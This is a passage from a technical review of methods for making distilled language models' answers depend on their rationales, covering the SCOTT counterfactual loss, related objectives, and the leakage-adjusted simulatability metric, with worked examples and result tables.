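|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, ignores every rationale | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.95 |
| Tags, follows only counterfactual rationales | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tags, follows every rationale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No tags, ignores every rationale | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 2.64 |
| No tags, follows every rationale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

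Questions in StrategyQA and CREAK have two possible answers, so the wrong answer is always the opposite of the gold answer. A student that can predict the gold answer can therefore get every counterfactual pair right from the question and the tag alone. Its loss is then zero, and using the rationale could not lower it.

The situation is different if the student is unsure. The 6.7-billion-parameter student of Ho and colleagues got 65% of StrategyQA questions right when it answered directly. If a student is that accurate and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.65, its loss averages about 0.65 per pair, and a clear rationale could remove nearly all of it. But with tags and two choices, reading the rationale helps in factual mode for the same reason as in counterfactual mode, because the student does not know the answer. The released code does give the counterfactual answer about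 20 times as much weight.

A student that ignores the rationale has a higher counterfactual loss when questions have more choices. CommonsenseQA has four wrong answers per question, and the question and the tag don't indicate which one the teacher argued for. The student can do no better than give each a probability of 0.25, so it gets 25% of these pairs right, with a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. On QASC, with seven wrong answers, it gets one in seven right, with a loss of ln 7, or 1.95. Guessing evenly among all five CommonsenseQA choices would give a loss of ln 5, or 1.61, so ruling out the gold answer lowers the loss by only 0.22. The student has to use the rationale to lower it any further.

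Each training question keeps the same wrong answer throughout, so a student that sees the pairs several times could memorise which wrong answer goes with which question and lower its training loss without using the rationales. Writing a rationale for every wrong choice, as GPT-NeoX did for PINTO, would prevent this, because the same question and tag would then appear with four different targets. It would also require the teacher to write four counterfactual rationales per question instead of one.

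Even when the loss requires the student to use the rationale, the student can satisfy it by copying the answer from the rationale instead of following the argument. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) observed this copying in students trained in the ordinary way on rationales for multiple-choice questions.

### How the tags let the shortcut survive

The second and third rows of the table are identical, which is a more serious problem for the method. A student that follows rationales only when it sees the counterfactual tag, and otherwise answers from the question, has the same loss as a student that always follows them. Under the factual tag, the training pairs are the same as in ordinary distillation, so the shortcut of answering from the question works equally well. The student also answers real questions under this tag.

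Without tags, the student could not separate the two cases so easily. A student that ignores its rationales would see the same input twice with two different targets. On a yes/no question, it would do best to give each answer a probability of 0.5, and its average loss could not fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. With more choices, it would do best to give the gold answer 0.5 and divide the rest among the wrong answers. In every case, removing the tags adds ln 2 to the loss of a student that ignores its rationales and nothing to the loss of one that follows them, because the tag carries one bit of information about which kind of pair the student is seeing, and one bit equals ln 2 in the units of this loss.

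A student without tags might still work out the missing bit from the rationale. On a yes/no question, it could judge whether the rationale is true, then give its own answer if so and the opposite if not. Its answer would then depend on the rationale but could contradict it. For example, given the greedy rationale about Sam Harris and Shiva, such a student would notice the false premise that Harris is a Hindu and answer yes, although the rationale concludes no and no is correct.

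Leaving out the tags could also reduce accuracy. Half of the student's training examples would teach it that the answer suggested by the question is wrong, so it would be less likely to fall back on prior knowledge when its own rationale was vague. The weighting in the released code would make this worse because it counts the wrong answer 20 times as much as the gold one. On yes/no questions, a student that ignored its rationales would minimize its loss by giving the wrong answer a probability of about 0.95. Anyone who trained without tags would first have to rebalance the losses.

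The tags thus protect accuracy by preserving the shortcut, though the size of both effects is unknown. The released code has a switch that turns the tags off, but Wang and colleagues report no comparison between students trained with and without them. Paul and colleagues reuse the loss, and their formulas contain no tag, but they did not make this comparison either.

But the student uses the same parameters in both modes, and a tag is only a few tokens of ordinary text at the start of its input. If training strengthens the rationale's effect on the answer in one mode, it will probably do so in the other too, unless the student learns to suppress that effect when it sees the factual tag. On most factual pairs it gains nothing by doing this, because a good rationale leads to the gold answer anyway.

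The exceptions are factual pairs whose rationales do not support the gold answer. On these pairs, the student lowers its loss by ignoring the rationale, so training pushes it to treat the two modes differently. Contrastive decoding made such rationales less common, so it should help the effect of counterfactual training carry over to factual mode.

The experiments support this reply, since editing the rationales changed accuracy in factual mode more after counterfactual training than before. This also held on CREAK, where a student could have satisfied the counterfactual loss by reading the tag and flipping its answer. Shared parameters make this transfer to factual mode likely, but the loss does not guarantee it, and the size of the effect may vary with the student, dataset and weighting.

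### Does answering wrongly in training harm accuracy?

In an independent implementation, students were much less accurate after counterfactual training than after training with rationales as a side task. Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model*, trained T5 students of two sizes on CommonsenseQA, with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the teacher. They added the factual and counterfactual losses without weights. The counterfactual student was less accurate than the side-task student by 12.7 points at 220 million parameters and by 6.2 points at 770 million.

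Hendriks and colleagues suggest that learning to answer incorrectly may have confused the students, but the order of rationale and answer could explain the gap just as well. The side-task student answers directly, while the counterfactual student has to write a rationale first. Ho and colleagues found that writing the rationale first lowered their student's score by 19 points on the same dataset, without any other change. To separate the two explanations, Hendriks and colleagues would have needed a rationale-first student trained without the counterfactual loss. Wang and colleagues trained rationale-first students with and without that loss, and their accuracy was about the same.

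Another result from the study is evidence against confusion as the main cause, at least for larger students. When Hendriks and colleagues added counterfactual training to side-task training, the smaller student's accuracy fell by 4.7 points, but the larger student's did not change significantly.

The study also asked 117 people to rate the students' explanations for questions that the students had answered correctly. Counterfactual training did not improve the ratings. On a five-point scale, explanations from the counterfactual students averaged about 4.0, and those from the side-task students scored 0.14 points higher. Hendriks and colleagues see this as contradicting the earlier claims for the method, but the ratings measure plausibility, whereas the counterfactual loss is meant to make the answer follow the rationale. The loss doesn't cover the rationale's tokens, so there is little reason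 to expect it to produce better-written explanations. The study did not test whether changing a rationale changed the answer.

Some loss of accuracy could also mean that the training worked, because a student that follows its rationales will follow their mistakes too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) points out that an error in an intermediate step can spread to later steps. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the student is following mistaken rationales or is confused.

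### The same loss in a separate reader

FRODO, a method by Paul and colleagues, comes closest to a version of the loss without tags. One small model generates a rationale, and a second takes the question and the rationale and gives the answer. The second model trains on correct rationales with correct answers, and on counterfactual rationales with wrong answers, using the same counterfactual loss as *SCOTT*. The formulas include no tag to tell the second model which kind of rationale it has received.

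The reader has a third loss, which compares the two rationales directly. Let *h*(*q*, *r*, *a*) be the score the reader gives to answer *a* before scores become probabilities. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\; 1 - [\,h(q, r, a^*) - h(q, r', a^*)\,]\big)$$

The formula in the paper has the opposite sign in front of the difference, which must be a misprint, since the stated aim is to widen the gap. Both scores use the same question and gold answer, and only the rationale changes. If the gold answer scores 4.0 with the correct rationale and 3.5 with the counterfactual one, the loss is 0.5. The loss is zero when the gap is at least 1. A reader that ignores its rationales always has a gap of zero and a loss of 1, regardless of the number of choices or how high it scores the gold answer. The loss therefore trains the reader to depend on its rationales on yes/no questions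 too.

To test the trained reader, Paul and colleagues gave it a question with a rationale that GPT-4 had written for an altered version of that question, and measured how many points of accuracy it lost. A larger loss indicates more dependence on the rationale. The results for T5 readers were:

| Training | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rationales only | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
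| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| FRODO without the ranking loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |

The counterfactual loss added 5.3 points on StrategyQA and 2.5 on QuaRel, more than the ranking loss did on either. These effects are moderate, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied across runs, so the QuaRel result in particular may not be reliable. The reader already had the ranking loss, which has much the same purpose, so the counterfactual loss might have made a larger difference if used alone.

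When Paul and colleagues removed the counterfactual loss from the training of a reader with 770 million parameters, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 4.1 points on all four of their datasets. This weakens the case that tags are needed to protect performance. But unlike a *SCOTT* student, the reader never has to write a rationale, so it has no second task that counterfactual training could disturb. The rationales also came from GPT-3, a much stronger teacher than GPT-NeoX. The experiment suggests that a student can learn from conflicting rationales without a tag, but it does not show what would happen to *SCOTT* without its tags.

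### Rewarding any change of answer

A more recent objective also pairs one question with two conflicting rationales, but names no wrong answer. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, let a model write its reasoning, then break it with a small edit, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. If *r* is the original reasoning and *r̃* the broken version, the loss is

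$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(a^* \mid q, r) \;-\; \lambda\, D\big(P(\cdot \mid q, r)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid q, \tilde r)\big)$$

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two answer distributions and *λ* sets how much it counts. The minus sign means that training pushes the distributions apart. A model that ignores its reasoning gives the same distribution twice, so *D* is zero and it earns no reduction.

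For a yes/no question, suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 after the original reasoning. If the edit lowers this to 0.5, *D* is 0.37. If it lowers it to 0.1, *D* is 1.76. The loss therefore rewards a reversal more than uncertainty, whereas PINTO's loss for damaged rationales only trained the model to be uncertain. With more than two answers, however, the loss gives no extra reward for the answer that the edited reasoning supports. A model that switched to an arbitrary number whenever it found a broken step would score very well on this loss. The counterfactual loss in *SCOTT* is stricter because it specifies which answer the student should give.

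Akter and colleagues measured how often an edit changed an answer that the model had got right. On GSM8K, edits changed 22.4% of these answers after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.1% after training with the new loss. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.5%. In one example, an edit turned a step into 20 + 8 = 12. The model with ordinary fine-tuning still answered 12, while the model trained with the new loss answered 28, the correct sum for the edited step.

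The training and test edits are of similar kinds, so part of the gain could come from learning to detect edits. When Akter and colleagues trained with a fixed set of operator swaps, the share was 71.3%, and they judged that model vulnerable to superficial tricks, such as ignoring a particular sign. They got the higher figure by training with a second model that learned to make varied edits, each of which had to make valid reasoning invalid. On kinds of edit absent from training, the share was between 64% and 76%, still far above ordinary fine-tuning.

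This approach needs no tags and presents the original and edited reasoning in the same mode, so it avoids the main weakness of the *SCOTT* objective. But it suits mathematics and logic better than commonsense questions. An argument about back pain contains no operator to swap, and a small edit might not change its conclusion. In a pilot on a commonsense dataset, Akter and colleagues edited causal connectives, time words and key entities. *SCOTT* instead has the teacher write a whole new argument, which takes more work but can support a chosen answer to almost any question.

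Other methods pursue the same goal. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards reasoning that lets a simulator predict the model's outputs on changed inputs. Some systems hide the question from the model that gives the answer.

### Changing the question instead of the rationale

Tao Feng and colleagues introduced a different method, also called "counterfactual distillation", in *Teaching Small Language Models Reasoning through Counterfactual Distillation* at the 2024 EMNLP conference on language processing. They have a large model alter questions so that the correct answers change, then train the student on both the altered and original questions.

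In the strawberry example, an altered question might ask about someone with a strong back who loves the outdoors. The answer becomes yes, and the teacher can support it with a true rationale. The student never has to give an answer that is wrong for its question, so it needs no tag and can safely learn to write every rationale in the training set.

Such pairs discourage the student from relying on superficial cues. A student that answered no to every question about picking strawberries would get one of the two versions wrong, and would have to learn that the person's back matters. But because each version still has only one correct answer, a student can reach zero loss by reading the question carefully and ignoring its rationale. Changing the question can therefore make the student more accurate at answering without its rationale. A test or training loss for dependence on the rationale has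 to keep the question fixed and change the rationale.

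## What leakage-adjusted simulatability measures

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), the main score in the *SCOTT* experiments, is computed from the predictions of a second model, the simulator, without changing any rationale. Hase and colleagues devised it in 2020, when researchers usually scored free-text explanations by their resemblance to human ones. The usual measure was BLEU, which counts the words and phrases two texts share.

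BLEU can mislead when a model makes a mistake. Suppose the gold answer is A, but the model answers B and gives an explanation that supports A. The explanation will probably resemble a human-written explanation for A and score well, although it gives no reason for answering B. Hase and colleagues wanted a score tied to the model's own answer. They considered helping others understand behaviour a central purpose of explaining it. A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs, so a useful explanation should make those outputs easier to predict.

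### Three predictions for each question

The experiments use T5-base as the simulator. It trains on the answers that the model under study (in *SCOTT*, the student) gave, right or wrong, so it learns to imitate that model rather than find the gold answer. Training inputs normally contain the question and the rationale, but a random share of them are missing one or the other entirely.

This random removal, known as dropout, prepares the simulator to work with incomplete inputs. Without it, the simulator relied too heavily on the rationales and did worse when given only the question than a model trained on questions alone. Using that weaker performance as the baseline would make every rationale look more helpful than it was.

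At test time the simulator predicts the student's answer three times: from the question alone, from the rationale alone, and from both. Let *c*<sub>q</sub>, *c*<sub>r</sub> and *c*<sub>qr</sub> be 1 if the corresponding prediction matches the student's answer and 0 if it does not. The rationale's effect on one question is *c*<sub>qr</sub> − *c*<sub>q</sub>, which is 1 if the rationale corrects the simulator, −1 if it misleads it, and 0 if it makes no difference. Averaged over all questions, this is the simulatability gain:

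$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}(q, r) - \text{Acc}(q)$$

The subtraction removes credit for answers that the simulator could predict without the rationale. The gain can be negative. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), a model got 57.0% of answers right from the question alone and 43.9% when it also had machine-generated rationales, a gain of −13.1 points.

The prediction from the rationale alone deals with label leakage. If it is correct, the rationale has given the answer away, and the question counts as a leaking case. Three examples from Hase and colleagues, paraphrased from CommonsenseQA, show how the classification works:

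| Question and answer to predict | Explanation | Leaks? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What might marathon runners who push themselves too hard be prone to? (exhaustion) | Running too hard will probably leave you exhausted. | Yes | 1 |
| Where is there likely to be more than just a kosher restaurant? (New York City) | The kosher restaurant is not in New York City. | Yes | 0 |
| When do people buy more products? (economic boom) | Being able to use. | No | −1 |

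A person wrote the last explanation by copying one of the wrong choices, and it turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. A rationale can also leak an answer without supporting it. The second explanation counts as leaking even though, read literally, it argues against New York City. The simulator presumably picked the city because the text names it.

### The formula and a worked example

LAS averages the effect separately over the *n*₁ leaking cases and the *n*₀ non-leaking ones, then gives the two averages equal weight:

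$$\text{LAS}_1 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{leaking}} (c_{qr} - c_q), \qquad \text{LAS}_0 = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{non-leaking}} (c_{qr} - c_q)$$

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{LAS}_1 + \text{LAS}_0)$$

A simulator may succeed because of the question, because the rationale states the answer, or because the rationale contains other information that bears on the answer. Hase and colleagues want to measure only the causal effect of this other information. They subtract the question-only prediction to account for the question, and compare cases within a group to hold leakage fixed. They weight the groups equally so that the larger one, usually the leaking group, doesn't dominate the result.

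Suppose a simulator predicts a student's answers to 1,000 questions, with these invented results:

| Group | Cases | Right from question alone | Right with rationale too | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 900 | 560 | 870 | +34.4 |
| Non-leaking | 100 | 40 | 30 | −10.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 900 | +30.0 |

The plain gain is 30 points, but LAS is 12.2, the average of 34.4 and −10. The plain gain does not show that rationales made prediction harder when they did not give the answer away, because those cases are only a tenth of the total.

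The two scores differ by an amount that depends on the share of leaking cases, *p*:

$$\text{gain} - \text{LAS} = \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(\text{LAS}_1 - \text{LAS}_0)$$

In the example, this is 0.4 × 44.4, or 17.8 points. The scores are equal only if exactly half the rationales leak or if leaking and non-leaking rationales help equally.

The adjustment limits the effect of leakage but does not remove it, since leaking cases still make up half of the score. In the example, the simulator gets 340 of the 900 leaking cases wrong when it sees only the question. Rationales that only stated the student's answer could let it get all 340 right, a gain of 37.8 points in that group, which is more than the real rationales achieved.

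Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault, since a good explanation often makes its conclusion obvious. By their simulator's estimate, about 85% of human explanations leak in CoS-E, a set of explanations for CommonsenseQA, and about 97% leak in e-SNLI, which explains the sentence pairs of SNLI. LAS is meant to show whether an explanation contributes anything besides making its conclusion obvious.

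### When almost every rationale leaks

The equal weights make LAS unstable if one group is very small. If 970 of 1,000 rationales leak, the other 30 determine half of the score. Correcting the simulator's prediction on one non-leaking case raises LAS<sub>0</sub> by a thirtieth and LAS by 1.7 points, whereas correcting it on a leaking case raises LAS by only 0.05 points. If every rationale leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

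A larger test set helps. SNLI has almost 10,000 test items, so around 300 human explanations would fall into the non-leaking group. Even so, the human explanations' score of 4.3 had a 95% confidence interval of about ±2 points. According to *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022), frequent leakage may overwhelm the averaging.

The groups are also harder to interpret on questions with two choices, as in StrategyQA and CREAK. A simulator that learns nothing from a rationale still guesses the answer half the time, so about half of all uninformative rationales would count as leaking. When its prediction from the rationale alone is wrong, it must have chosen the opposite answer, so half of the score would come from cases in which the rationale misled the simulator or the simulator guessed wrong by chance. Hase and colleagues tested only tasks with three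 choices, where the problem is milder.

To check whether dividing rationales into just two groups distorted the results, the researchers converted the simulator's confidence into a graded measure of leakage and tried between 2 and 100 groups. LAS typically changed by less than a point. The choice of training run and simulator mattered much more.

### The original scores

Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those of four kinds of T5 system, all trained on human explanations. For the human row, the simulator predicted the human answer. The table gives LAS with 95% confidence intervals:

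| Source of the explanations | SNLI | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| One model explains, a second reads the explanation and answers | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 3.8 ± 1.8 |
| One model explains every choice, a second reads the explanations and answers | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 10.3 ± 3.4 |
| One model answers and, as a separate task, explains without its answer | −15.8 ± 1.8 | −7.1 ± 3.6 |
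| One model answers, then explains that answer | 4.3 ± 4.1 | −1.3 ± 4.0 |

The system that explained every choice, a forerunner of PINTO's design, came closest to human scores across both datasets. The model that explained without access to its own answer scored lowest. Its explanations tended to mislead the simulator when they did not leak.

These results also show why the simulator's accuracy with the rationale is a poor score by itself. On SNLI, given the question and the rationale, the simulator predicted the last system's answers with 99.97% accuracy and the human answers with 98.4%, yet their LAS scores were almost the same. Overall, neither this accuracy nor BLEU correlated with LAS.

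The system in the second row resembles a rationale-first student, and the system in the last row resembles an answer-first student. The answer-first system scored higher than the rationale-first system on SNLI, although the intervals overlap, and lower on CommonsenseQA. As in the PINTO experiments, a system that answers first can still get a positive score.

Small differences in LAS should be interpreted cautiously because scores vary between random seeds. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything with two other seeds, the score of −15.8 on SNLI became −5.6 and −4.7, and the score of 10.3 on CommonsenseQA became 7.2 and 13.4. The order of the systems mostly stayed the same. Replacing the simulator with RoBERTa-Large changed the score for human explanations on SNLI from 4.3 to −1.1, even though the explanations and answers were unchanged. LAS therefore measures how useful a set of rationales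 is to a particular simulator, and scores from different simulators are not comparable.

### Comparison with human judgement

To test whether T5 was a reasonable substitute for a human observer, three of the authors did the simulator's task themselves on 600 items. They made 1,800 predictions, three for each item: one from the question, one from the explanation and one from both. Nobody saw the same item in two forms.

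The human and T5 classifications of leakage had a rank correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no association and 1 means identical order. The correlation was 0.29 for the explanation's effect on each item. Both are statistically significant, but the second is modest. When an explanation corrected T5's prediction, it also corrected the human simulator's in only 31% of cases. In another 65%, it made no difference to the human, who could often predict the answer from the question alone.

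The errors in detecting leakage were mostly missed leaks. People could recover the answer from 87 (41%) of the 214 explanations that T5 classed as non-leaking. The sample deliberately included more non-leaking cases than usual, so the figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary data, but it suggests that the non-leaking group, which supplies half of the score, contains many explanations that do leak. One reason may be the training settings. For CommonsenseQA, Hase and colleagues settled on a weight of zero for predictions from the explanation alone, so the simulator was not trained on the task that defines leakage.

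Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between observers. People were better at predicting people's answers, and models at predicting models' answers, by 12.8 points on average. A rationale may help another T5 model in ways that would not help a person. The human simulators also had no training period to learn how a model tends to answer, whereas T5 trained on thousands of that model's answers.

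Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate explanations from 1 to 5, and the ratings did not correlate well with LAS. Among leaking explanations for CommonsenseQA, those that misled the simulator averaged 2.39, those that made no difference 2.65, and those that corrected it 2.58. Leakage was the best predictor of a high rating, even though raters were instructed to mark down explanations that only repeat the answer.

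This is a weaker objection to LAS than it may seem, because the score is supposed to discount leakage and so should differ from the ratings of people who reward leakage. Still, a rise in LAS gives little reason to expect that people will find the explanations better. The ratings concern plausibility, and Hase and colleagues intended LAS to measure something closer to faithfulness.

### Training explanations to suit a simulator

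If simulatability is a good measure of explanations, it might also serve as a training objective. Hase and colleagues tried this by training a model and its simulator together. The model's answers followed the usual loss, but its explanations also earned a reward:

$$\text{reward} = \alpha \log P_S(\hat a \mid q, r) - (1-\alpha)\log P_S(\hat a \mid r)$$

Here *P*<sub>S</sub> is the simulator's probability and *â* is the model's answer. The first term rewards an explanation that makes the answer predictable when combined with the question. The second penalises an explanation that makes the answer predictable on its own, since the simplest way to help the simulator is to state the answer. The best values of *α* were 0.8 for CommonsenseQA and 0.9 for SNLI, so the penalty had much less weight than the reward.

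An explanation consists of separate words, so its reward does not provide a smooth slope for training to follow. Hase and colleagues tried two ways around this. The more stable one treated the choice of each word as gradual when computing how to adjust the model. It reduced leakage for the answer-then-explain model on CommonsenseQA from 85.6% to 75.2%, and changed LAS as follows:

| Model | SNLI before | SNLI after | CommonsenseQA before | CommonsenseQA after |
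|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains without its answer | −15.8 | −10.1 | −7.1 | −6.3 |
| Answers, then explains that answer | 4.3 | 3.0 | −1.3 | 3.1 |

Of these four changes, only the rise from −15.8 to −10.1 was statistically significant. It is hard to attribute even that rise to the new objective, because retraining the same model with other seeds and no simulator reward gave −5.6 and −4.7, both better than the optimised score. The significance test resampled the data but did not account for variation between training runs.

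Training with the other method, reinforcement learning, was unstable and lowered the answer-then-explain model's score on CommonsenseQA from −1.3 to −9.2. Neither method significantly changed the accuracy of the models' own answers.

### The answer as its own rationale

*FRAME* tests metrics of this family with a rationale containing only the model's answer. No rationale is more consistent with an answer than the answer itself, so a good consistency metric should score it highest. With a pretrained T5 simulator trained on the model's predictions, the bare answer produced a plain gain of 18.6 points on one version of CoS-E and 22.2 on another. The simulator's accuracy with the bare answer was 1.3 to 1.5 times its average accuracy with other rationales, including human explanations.

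An answer alone contains almost no information about how the model reached it, as *FRAME* acknowledges. An unadjusted gain of 20 points in simulator accuracy could therefore come from rationales that give good reasons, from rationales that state the answer, or from both. LAS groups examples by leakage to try to separate these causes.

*FRAME* also found that the gain from a bare answer differed by 23 to 33 points between questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, although the rationale was equally informative in both cases. This is probably because a simulator with some knowledge of the subject can often predict a correct answer from the question, which leaves the rationale little to add, but cannot easily predict a mistake. A less accurate student could therefore get a higher gain with rationales that are no better. Splitting the cases by leakage does not correct for this,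 because both halves of LAS use the same question-only baseline.

Replacing T5 with a modern language model does not solve these problems. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) prompted such models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test items, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, the models scored above 70% without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, so they must have matched at least 40% of its mistakes by solving the task themselves. Explanations of example predictions then made little difference.

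Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" removed this shortcut but created another. The highest-scoring explanations simply named the class, which revealed to the simulator what each label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including a baseline that only names the class in every such comparison, to show how much of a score leakage alone would produce. Other recent work changes the prediction task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model predicts another model's answers to altered questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares the predictions that people and models make with and without explanations.

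### The formula in *SCOTT*

For the *SCOTT* experiments, Wang and colleagues name LAS as their metric and cite Hase and colleagues, but the formulas they print have no leakage groups. For the teacher's rationales, the simulator predicts the gold answer *a*\*:

$$\text{Acc}(qr \to a^*) - \text{Acc}(q \to a^*)$$

For the student's rationales, it predicts the student's own answer, *â*:

$$\text{Acc}(qr \to \hat a) - \text{Acc}(q \to \hat a)$$

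Both are plain simulatability gains. The first is the metric that *REV* (2022) calls rationale quality and distinguishes from LAS. That metric comes from Wiegreffe and colleagues, who added noise to inputs and used gold answers because the noise often made their models' own predictions impossible to simulate. *SCOTT* describes LAS in nearly the same words that Wiegreffe and colleagues use for the plain gain.

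The description of the simulators leaves the question open. Wang and colleagues implemented "each" simulator as a fine-tuned T5-large. They may have trained one model on questions and another on questions with rationales, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did. Those two models would be enough for the printed formulas, but the leakage groups also need a prediction from the rationale alone. "Each" could also refer to separate simulators for the teacher and for each student, any of which might have made all three predictions.

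There are also reasons to think they ran the full metric. They call the difference in accuracy the "core idea" of LAS, so the formulas may be a summary that leaves out the last step. Hase and colleagues had also released their code, which would have been the easiest way to compute an LAS score. On the other hand, the adjustment distinguishes LAS from earlier measures, and other papers that define LAS include the groups, as *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024) does.

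Related descriptions also omit the groups. In the earlier PINTO paper, Wang and colleagues define LAS by how well a rationale helps a simulator predict the model's answer. They don't mention the groups there, although they note elsewhere that rationales often leak. Amazon Science uses the metric's full name but describes only the prediction of the student's outputs. The released *SCOTT* code saves each question with the student's rationale and answer but contains no simulator, so neither the *SCOTT* paper nor its code shows which version of LAS produced the published scores.

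### Why the version matters for contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding tends to favour words that state the answer, so it may make more rationales leak. The plain gain could then rise without any improvement in the reasons they give. Keeping the invented gains from the worked example (+34.4 points for leaking rationales and −10 for the others) and changing only the share that leak gives:

| Share of rationales that leak | Plain gain | LAS |
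|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 70% | 21.1 | 12.2 |
| 90% | 30.0 | 12.2 |
| 95% | 32.2 | 12.2 |

A method that raised leakage from 70% to 95% would increase the plain gain by 11 points, making the rationales appear better, but would leave LAS unchanged. In practice, the gains within each group would not stay fixed as they do in the table, but the table shows how much of a difference between two decoding methods could come from leakage alone.

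The comparison of teachers is the most exposed to this problem, because the simulator there predicts the gold answer, which the teacher had already seen. However, the human evaluation suggested that leakage does not fully explain contrastive decoding's higher scores, and examples in the paper's appendix also suggest this. For five StrategyQA questions, all five rationales from greedy decoding end by stating the conclusion, as do all five from contrast with a wrong answer and three of the five from contrast with an empty answer. Greedy decoding therefore gave the answer away at least as often here as contrastive decoding did. But Wang and colleagues chose these examples because annotators preferred the contrastive versions, so they do not show how often each method leaks across a whole dataset.

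The effect of counterfactual training on the student is easier to interpret because it can be measured by comparing students that learned from the same teacher's rationales. The counterfactual loss covers only the answer, so it is most likely to change how often the student's answer matches the conclusion it has just written. If a rationale concludes "waterfall" and the student answers "river bank", a simulator will probably predict "waterfall" and be wrong. If training changes the student's answer to "waterfall", the same prediction will be right.

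This would count as an improvement under the plain gain, which is reasonable because the rationale and answer agree better. It would also move the case from the non-leaking group to the leaking one, because the rationale alone would now reveal the student's answer. The effect on LAS would depend on the other cases in each group, and could be large if the non-leaking group is small. The leakage adjustment is therefore most useful for comparing ways of writing rationales, and can obscure a simple gain in consistency.

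A replication could report both versions from the same predictions. It would need the simulator's accuracy with the question alone, the rationale alone, and both, as well as the share of cases that leak and the gain in each group. A row for rationales that contain only the answer would show how much of the plain gain is possible without giving any reason.

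## What the trained students did

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned seven kinds of student, all T5 models with 3 billion parameters. Four learned from factual pairs alone, each with rationales from a different source: people, greedy decoding, contrastive decoding against an empty answer, or contrastive decoding against a wrong answer. The other three each used one of the machine-written sets and added counterfactual pairs. The student trained on human rationales had no counterfactual version because annotators had not written rationales for wrong answers. For comparison, the researchers also prompted the teacher, GPT-NeoX, to explain and then answer. They used fine-tuned T5-large models as simulators and averaged every result over five random seeds.

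The final paper presents these results as bar charts. The numbers below are the bar labels from an earlier version, in which Wang and colleagues drew the same conclusions. The printed formulas for LAS leave out the leakage groups, so the scores may be plain simulatability gains.

### The order of the teachers

The first scores concern the training rationales themselves, and measure how much they helped a simulator predict the gold answer:

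| Source of the rationales | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | CREAK | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.5 | 15.2 | 15.7 | 45.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 12.4 | 26.0 | 18.3 | 39.8 |
| Contrast with an empty answer | 18.7 | 29.9 | 19.4 | 50.8 |
| Contrast with a wrong answer | 21.1 | 33.0 | 21.9 | 52.1 |

Wang and colleagues report that contrastive decoding does best and that greedy rationales are less consistent with the gold answers than human ones. The second finding holds for CommonsenseQA and QASC, but on StrategyQA and CREAK the greedy rationales are more consistent than the human ones.

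### Simulatability and accuracy of the students

For the students, the simulator predicts the student's own answer. Each entry gives accuracy and then LAS:

| System | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | CREAK | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-NeoX | 38.4 / 11.7 | 55.3 / 1.1 | 67.7 / 7.6 | 32.6 / 32.0 |
| Human rationales | 75.7 / 8.7 | 63.6 / 3.4 | 81.4 / 14.0 | 68.6 / 43.8 |
| Greedy | 75.2 / 10.6 | 61.5 / 19.4 | 79.9 / 16.2 | 65.0 / 41.4 |
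| Empty-answer contrast | 74.9 / 13.2 | 61.4 / 22.4 | 79.5 / 17.3 | 62.1 / 42.6 |
| Wrong-answer contrast | 75.3 / 16.0 | 60.6 / 20.8 | 80.2 / 17.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 |
| Greedy + counterfactual | 75.0 / 15.2 | 60.7 / 25.6 | 79.7 / 16.0 | 63.7 / 39.9 |
| Empty-answer contrast + counterfactual | 74.9 / 17.7 | 61.5 / 28.5 | 79.3 / 18.4 | 63.0 / 46.6 |
| Wrong-answer contrast + counterfactual | 75.4 / 17.9 | 60.8 / 29.4 | 78.5 / 21.9 | 63.5 / 45.3 |

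Counterfactual training raised LAS in 10 of 12 comparisons, by 3.5 points on average over all 12. LAS fell only for the greedy students on CREAK, by 0.2 points, and on QASC, by 1.5. The largest gains, between 6.1 and 8.6 points, were on StrategyQA, even though a student can in principle satisfy the counterfactual loss on yes/no questions by reading the tag and reversing its answer.

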